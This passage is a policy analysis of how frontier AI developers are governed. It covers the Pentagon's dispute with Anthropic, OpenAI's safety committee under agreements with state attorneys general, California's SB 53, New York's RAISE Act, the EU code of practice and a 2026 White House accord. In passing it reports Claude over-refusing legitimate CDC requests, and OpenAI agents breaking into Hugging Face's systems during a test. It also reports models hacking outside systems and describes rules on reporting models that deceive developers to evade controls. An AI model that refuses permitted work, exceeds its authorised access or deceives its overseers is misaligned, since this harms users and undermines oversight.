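The department has been moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic may not get the work back even if it wins in court.

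### Requiring controls and overriding limits

Whether purchasing power helps a developer's safety staff depends largely on the contract's terms. A buyer can require a company to have internal controls or to give up limits it set for itself.

| Contract term | What the company must do | Can it set stricter limits on use? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics clause | Have a code of ethics and report fraud; larger contractors also need internal controls | Yes |
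| Cybersecurity certification | Meet security requirements and prove it | Yes |
| December 2025 AI memorandum | Hand over its use policy and documentation; follow two principles on outputs | Mostly, unless the limits conflict with those principles |
| "Any lawful use" | Allow every use that the law allows | No |

The ethics clause and the cybersecurity scheme strengthen the staff who run the controls. Under an "any lawful use" term, safety staff can still test a model and report that it often mistakes civilians for soldiers, but the company can't respond by ruling out one kind of use. It has to refuse the whole contract or accept the risk, and a manager with a sales target will probably find it easier to defend a narrow limit than a lost contract.

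The department can reasonably reply that a truck maker doesn't tell the army where to drive its trucks. The armed forces also have their own lawyers and testers, and they answer to Congress, while Anthropic answers to its directors and shareholders. If every supplier could add its own rules, a commander using software from five companies would have to remember five sets of rules.

This reply works better for some limits than for others. Anthropic's concern about autonomous weapons was mainly about Claude's reliability, which Anthropic is well placed to judge. Its concern about surveillance was partly that the law is out of date, which in a democracy is normally for Congress to fix. A buyer that overrides a limit based on reliability may be ignoring technical evidence, while overriding one based on outdated law is closer to winning a political argument.

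A contract could let the department overrule the developer's warning about reliability, but only after a named official had read the test results and recorded the reasons. This would respect both the government's authority and the developer's knowledge. The developer would have no veto, but its safety staff would know that an official had to answer their warning.

Exclusion affects a company's decisions much more than an ordinary contract dispute does. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million by refusing the department's terms, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted evidence that restoring the measures it had blocked would cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. As the blog Notice & Comment points out, the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures but used a rarely invoked law instead.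 Anthropic now argues that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Others in the industry seem to share this concern. The court docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse includes briefs supporting Anthropic from technology trade associations and from employees of two of its main competitors, OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

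So far, though, the pressure has changed who supplies the department more than it has changed Anthropic, which gave up the work and kept its two limits. A developer that depended more on military sales might have given in. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the department may come to rely on the developers least likely to tell it that a model isn't ready.

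The appeals court's reasoning could also affect how developers train their models. According to ABC News, the majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions as well as the unresolved contract dispute. Developers routinely train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and these refusals can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A developer's safety staff might now have to consider whether training a model to refuse something could count against the company when it bids for military work. They could reduce that risk by agreeing with the department in advance on what the model will refuse and letting the department's testers check the model's behavior.

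## OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had influence over OpenAI because it had started as a charity. When OpenAI changed its corporate form in October 2025, they made it promise in writing that its nonprofit's safety committee would keep the power to stop the release of a model.

### Charity law as a lever

A charity has no shareholders to object if its managers misuse its assets, so American states rely largely on their attorneys general to prevent misuse. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that covers charities doing business or holding assets in California, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI is based in California but has been a Delaware nonprofit since 2015. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's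 case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

From 2019 OpenAI ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary that its nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation must consider interests besides its shareholders', but its board decides how to weigh them, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains. The nonprofit would have held shares in the new corporation and funded work in health care, education and science.

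Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Some groups wanted them to go further than they eventually did. More than 60 California nonprofits argued that OpenAI should transfer its assets to an independent charity, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. They cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said a similar petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable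 purpose.

In May 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring took effect on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group, and special shares that let it appoint the company's directors. California signed its memorandum on 27 October, and Delaware issued a "statement of no objection" the next day. Each document sets out the conditions on which the attorney general agreed not to oppose the deal, rather than granting a licence.

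This kind of pressure works only on a developer with charitable assets to protect, so it would not work on one that had always been an ordinary company. It is strongest when the charity wants to do something an attorney general could challenge in court.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The two documents have largely the same terms. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees how the company develops and releases models. The Foundation and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

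If tests place a new model just below OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons risk but the committee thinks the tests were too easy, the committee can still hold the model back. Managers can't overrule it by pointing out that the model passed.

The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. The chair may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The memorandum named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair. It also required that, within a year, a second Foundation director not sit on the company's board.

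The company's certificate of incorporation must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, and not the financial interests of shareholders. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director therefore can't argue for an early release on the grounds that it would raise the share price. But the director could argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead serves humanity. The rule does not clearly exclude that argument, so its effect depends heavily on how directors understand the mission.

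The argument is harder to sustain because the company must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. That promise makes little sense if the mission is simply to win. On the other hand, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The memorandum, however, refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which had to stay the same during the restructuring.

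OpenAI must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Foundation rights to appoint the company's directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but he cannot veto the change. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing.

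Safety was not all that California wanted. The first term in the memorandum keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

### How much was new

A few days later, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quoted Kolter as saying that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The memorandum's wording supports him. The committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release, and its approval right must be "consistent with current practice". OpenAI's board had set out the committee's authority in a September 2024 resolution. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee that year.

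The memorandum mainly made it harder for OpenAI to take those powers away. A board can normally reverse its own resolution without telling anyone. OpenAI must now notify California first, and a San Francisco court can hear any dispute. But the memorandum also ties the approval right to past practice, which outsiders can't check because the 2024 resolution isn't public.

Whether the outcome was an improvement depends on what it is compared with. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the original plan.

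| | Before the restructuring | OpenAI's December 2024 plan | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Safety and security decisions, and the appointment of company directors |
| What can the attorneys general oversee? | The nonprofit's control of the business | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 agreed terms |
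| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence? | Yes | No | No |

The campaigners still thought the restructuring contradicted OpenAI's charitable purpose, but called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan. Under that plan, only shareholders could have sued over the company's neglect of its mission. Now, if the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could act against the Foundation's directors for failing in their duty to the mission. The campaigners also expected regular meetings to make oversight more active than under the old structure, in which the attorneys general had broader powers but no fixed schedule for using them.

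### Independence, staff and enforcement

Critics objected most to the overlap between the two boards. In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Two directors appointed in July run banks that are OpenAI customers.

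The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, and the company's own compliance officer helps provide it. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly.

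Some overlap has advantages, because directors who sit on the company's board hear about its plans early and can question managers directly. Kolter's right to attend meetings is supposed to give him the same knowledge without the same duties to shareholders, so he may be better placed than his colleagues to delay a profitable model.

The committee had four members in late 2025, all part-time directors, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US military's Cyber Command. Four people with other jobs can't follow all the work of OpenAI's thousands of employees without help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to support its oversight of the company. The Foundation didn't make its first full-time hires until March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive that September. At a trial in May,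 Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

The memorandum gives the Foundation a way to fix this. The company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. But most of the Foundation directors who would request these resources also sit on the board of the company that would have to provide them.

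Enforcement is uncertain too. The memorandum doesn't set a fixed penalty for a breach or define a "safety and security" issue. The contract that creates the committee's approval right isn't public, although OpenAI must give California a copy. Unlike the FTC's 2019 order against Facebook, the memorandum doesn't require the chief executive to certify compliance or an outside assessor to check it. It lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the major changes that need 21 days' notice.

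Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could turn out to be just "words on paper".

### What the committee has done

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered under oath in May 2026, during a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sought to undo the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody at the company had resisted. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

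This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers propose. Kolter didn't identify the models or explain what was wrong with them, so the testimony doesn't show whether the delays prevented any harm. If the delays came before October 2025, the agreements can't have caused them. The lack of resistance could mean managers respect the committee or that it asked for only short delays.

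In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Staff had noticed warning signs in the preceding weeks, but there is no public record of whether anyone told the committee. If nobody did, OpenAI had much the same problem as Blue Bell, whose board apparently never heard about the positive listeria tests. If the committee knew, it either accepted the risk or asked for changes that didn't work.

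The committee's power to halt a release was not much use here, because the agents were running on models still in testing. The committee also oversees development, so it could presumably have demanded safer tests, but only if it had heard about problems long before a model's final review.

After the break-in, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reported on 10 September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. The committee works in private, so his silence doesn't show that it was inactive, but it does leave OpenAI's statement as the main public evidence of what the committee did after the break-in.

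The same report said the committee had the final say on releases, including that of Astra, the model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, because the existing version didn't specify safeguards for it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI gave Astra the rating without updating the framework, although it had paused some of the model's training and testing and said it would revise the framework. The committee's power to go beyond the written thresholds matters most when the written rules are out of date, as they were here. Whether or how the committee used that power for Astra is not public.

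### The September review and a new director

In a September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record on 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including the committee's power to halt releases, for which it relied on Kolter's testimony. It presumed compliance on another eight, including the committee's approval right and the regular meetings with the attorneys general, mostly because it had found no sign of a breach. For most of the commitments, the campaigners either assumed compliance or could not confirm it.

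The review rated three commitments "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the resources for the Foundation and the independence of the company's directors. The evidence on resources is fairly strong, since an organisation that announces its other hires would probably announce oversight staff too. The evidence on the mission-only rule is weaker. The campaigners inferred a possible breach from the break-in and other incidents, but directors who thought only about the mission could still have misjudged a risk or not known about it. Showing a breach would require meeting minutes or emails in which directors weighed safety against money. In 2025 the campaigners had asked the attorneys general to require a written record of the committee's reasons at the time of each important decision.

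On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. He had helped develop a standard method of training language models at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. He doesn't sit on the company's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners a year after the agreement, called this the bare minimum because nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards.

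The appointment probably matters more for the committee than for the board as a whole. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee's own work is still hard to judge by that standard.

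The attorneys general can demand information that is not public. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the autumn of 2026, according to Baker (2026), *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. On 16 November, California sued both the company and the Foundation over the break-in. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and nuisance law instead of the memorandum. Those laws let the state seek penalties for what OpenAI did without first proving what its directors knew or considered.

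## Frontier AI laws, the EU code and the White House accord

The attorneys general's agreements bind only OpenAI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has covered every large frontier developer since January 2026, whatever its corporate form. It requires these companies to describe how they govern themselves but largely lets them choose the arrangements. The European Union's code of practice and the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 are more specific about who inside a company should do what. However, developers can decline to sign the code, and nobody can enforce the accord.

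### What California requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained one, or started to, has some duties under the law. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

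A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The ninth subject is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out the rest.

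SB 53 contains little else about a developer's structure. A company could cover the ninth subject by accurately describing a large risk department with direct access to the board, or a single manager who both approves each release and sets its date. Quality staff at a nuclear plant have a legal right to independence from cost and schedule, but SB 53 gives a developer's safety staff no such right.

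Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

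Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

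Suppose a model breaks into another company's computers during a test and copies files. Nobody is hurt, so the duty to report depends on whether the model deceived its developer and how much evidence the incident gives of catastrophic risk. The developer judges this first, and if it decides the incident doesn't qualify, the state may never hear about it.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a serious danger or a breach of the law, their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. A large developer must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except that anyone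 accused in a report doesn't receive it.

This reporting channel is the most specific internal structure that SB 53 requires. It gives employees a set way to get bad news to the directors, which Blue Bell and Boeing seem to have lacked. But an engineer who notices a danger while training a model may not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection, because assessing risk isn't the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law would still cover the engineer, but mainly for reporting that the company had broken a law.

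Under the law's disclosure rules, a company can face a penalty for failing to publish a framework, making misleading statements about it or not following it. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

### Promising less

Punishing companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to four weeks of testing before every release breaks the law if it stops after three, but a violation is much harder to prove if the developer committed only to "appropriate" testing.

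In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI similarly divides its commitments between two frameworks. Companies can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since one that a court may have to interpret needs more careful wording than a statement of research policy. But having two also lets them keep their more ambitious promises out of the text that the state can most easily enforce. SB 53 limits this somewhat by forbidding materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

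A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also write exceptions into the framework in advance. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company that used such an exception in its California framework would still be following the framework.

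### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind this kind of law. Regulating AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to give officials better evidence before they choose stricter rules. Because the companies have much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

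The approach comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics wrote after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and let the attorney general sue over serious harm.

So far California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. The Office of Emergency Services can read summaries and collect incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't authorise it to inspect a developer's offices or test its models. The attorney general can investigate, but usually needs a reason to suspect a violation. Ziosi and the other contributors want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

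They also point out that California still has to decide which companies the policy should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. The 10^26 threshold is easy to apply, but it will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing power. Officials could accept a paragraph saying that a committee reviews each release. If they asked who sits on the committee, what it can block and how often it has blocked something, companies would have to answer, and some might have to change the committee first.

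### New York and Illinois

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and closely matches SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and the same duty to publish a framework and follow it.

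RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. RAISE has no special protection for whistleblowers, so employees have to rely on New York's general law, which covers people who report lawbreaking or a substantial danger to the public.

The biggest difference may be the regulator. RAISE creates an AI office with the power to write rules inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Since 2017 the department has required financial companies to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. Its staff are therefore used to asking who is responsible for a risk and whom that person reports to, and they could ask AI developers the same questions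 as far as the new law allows.

Illinois has also adopted a framework modelled on California's, according to Ziosi. The descriptions of internal governance that California's officials accept as adequate could therefore influence what developers report to three states.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It requires the companies behind models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies should organise this work, which the Act does not.

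Under Commitment 8 of the EU code, a signatory assigns clear responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the company. The code divides these responsibilities into four jobs and describes an arrangement that would normally be acceptable.

| Job | What it involves | Who would normally do it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or another independent body |
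| Ownership | Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or a similar body whether the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or equivalent, with outside help where appropriate |

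This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. A signatory that follows the whole arrangement is presumed to have met this part of the commitment. It may organise itself differently to suit its size and structure, but must then be ready to explain why its own arrangement works.

The rule for the monitoring executive is the closest equivalent in these texts to the independence of nuclear quality staff. Under the standard arrangement, a chief scientist who is eager to release a model can't also be the executive who monitors its risks. But the rule doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto, so the chief scientist could still get the model released over that executive's objections.

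Commitment 8 also requires that the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the code had existed when OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power, OpenAI would have had to consider whether the shortage was compatible with it. Signatories also promise to encourage a healthy risk culture, which is harder for outsiders to judge than a team's computing power. They can do this, for instance, by letting staff challenge decisions and by avoiding incentives for excessive risk-taking.

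The code's rules on reporting incidents are broader than California's. A signatory must send its first report to the EU's AI Office within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model. It would have to report a theft even if nobody had been hurt, whereas SB 53 wouldn't necessarily require it to tell California.

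### What signing the code changes

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the code adequate in August 2025, so signatories can rely on it to show compliance with the Act until formal European standards are ready. A company that refuses to sign has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions.

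In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break these parts of the Act up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which makes the code partly a form of duty-based liability.

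OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Commitment 8 therefore doesn't apply to Meta, although the Act's duties do. Fourteen months later, Meta signed the White House accord, which also calls for internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee but carries no fines.

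### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems during tests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI.

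Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
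2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people who run the controls and the internal and external auditors, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

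The accord names more parts of a control system than SB 53 does. A developer can comply with SB 53 by describing how it uses outsiders, even if it rarely does, while the accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator as a standard part of the system. The accord's second layer does roughly the job of internal audit. But as reported, the accord includes nothing like the separate executive in the European code, who is supposed to challenge the research and product teams while they are still making decisions.

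The board committee also depends on what other people tell it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI already had a safety committee by then.

| | SB 53 | EU code | White House accord |
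|---|---|---|---|
| Internal checks | The company describes its own practices | A monitoring executive, and internal audit or an equivalent | An internal team |
| Outside checks on governance and controls | The company describes how it uses third parties | Where appropriate | An auditor or evaluator |
| Board's role | Sees whistleblowers' reports every quarter | A committee or other independent body oversees risk | An independent committee oversees all the checks |
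| Enforcer | California's attorney general | European Commission, under the AI Act | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | None |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. When asked how the government would deal with harmful uses of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

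The FTC could perhaps bring a case against a developer that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor, as it did with broken privacy promises. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer writes the four layers into its California framework and then doesn't follow them. A careful company lawyer would therefore probably advise leaving the layers out or describing them loosely.

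Signatories and others disagree about whether the accord is enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Basu contrasts Amodei's reaction with that of David Sacks, a Trump adviser who announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

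The sceptics can point to defence contractors, who promised to report fraud voluntarily, but the government eventually had to replace those promises with a rule. According to Mascellino, the AI companies accepted in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If Congress does legislate, those standards will be the obvious place for it to start.

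### How the published frameworks score

Researchers can compare what developers publish more easily than what developers do. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that work. The governance criteria included who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and whether the company has internal audit and board oversight.

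The overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost no company had quantified the risk it would accept or specified the capabilities that would make it pause development. Few had a systematic way to look for unforeseen risks.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52 percent if it copied the best existing practice from the other frameworks on every criterion. By this measure, a law that made every developer match its best competitor on each criterion would be a large improvement, but it would still leave out about half of what the researchers expect from a mature safety-critical industry.

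These scores depend on the choice of criteria, some of which may suit chemical plants better than AI. They are also based only on what a company writes in its framework. A company that never mentions its good internal audit department would score badly, and a company whose department does very little could raise its score by writing about it at length. Such padding is now riskier for any company that uses the same text in California, because SB 53 punishes developers for not following their frameworks.

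The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, also assesses companies' conduct. For the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts graded eight companies on evidence that included public documents and their survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. The two exercises used different methods and people but found similarly poor performance. They aren't fully independent, because both relied heavily on the same published frameworks.

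### Internal audit and the view from outside

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for adding internal auditors to these systems. Because the auditors would answer to the board, directors wouldn't have to rely on managers to tell them about risks. The auditors could also check whether people follow the company's procedures and take concerns from whistleblowers. Schuett accepts that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors who don't understand AI will miss the important problems.

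Testing a model can show that it refuses to help with a biological weapon, but not whether the company ran the same test on its last six models, whether anyone changed the pass mark shortly before a release, or whether the board heard about it. The internal auditor Schuett proposes could check all of this. Gomez and colleagues found little sign of such checks, although Anthropic's 2024 policy promised that outsiders would review about once a year whether the company had followed its main procedures.

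In October 2026 Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's risk report, published in August, had understated the acceleration.

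METR's finding is a good argument for the accord's third layer, because an outsider with access to the data corrected the company's account. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

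Anthropic also gave this access voluntarily. An outsider who relies on voluntary access has reason to stay on good terms with the company, although METR criticised Anthropic anyway. California or New York could make the access more dependable by requiring developers to show an approved evaluator the full evidence, even if the public saw only a summary.

### Whose practice became law

Edelman's main example of legal endogeneity was judges gradually deferring to companies' personnel procedures. With AI, legislators seem to have written companies' practices into statute within about two years.

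Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks too. The following year, the European code required its signatories to have such frameworks, and SB 53 made them a legal duty.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists elements that the companies' documents shared, including capability thresholds, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safeguards for release, internal accountability and a process for updates. All of these are also among the ten subjects in SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

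An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Few developers had such audits, and the legislature removed the requirement. METR's list also includes the conditions under which a company would stop developing or releasing a model. In Seoul, the companies had promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 doesn't require a framework to contain such a condition, so on this point it requires less than the companies had already promised.

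Under the European code, by contrast, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Commitment 8 of the code incorporates the three lines model, which banks and other large companies already used. Most AI developers had no visible internal audit function, so the commitment did more than record their existing practice.

Lawmakers also added measures that no company had adopted voluntarily in the same form, such as regular reports to the state on internal use and fines for ignoring a framework. SB 53's anonymous reporting channel is less clearly new, because Anthropic's 2024 policy already promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. But California made such a channel compulsory for every large developer and specified how often the directors must hear about it.

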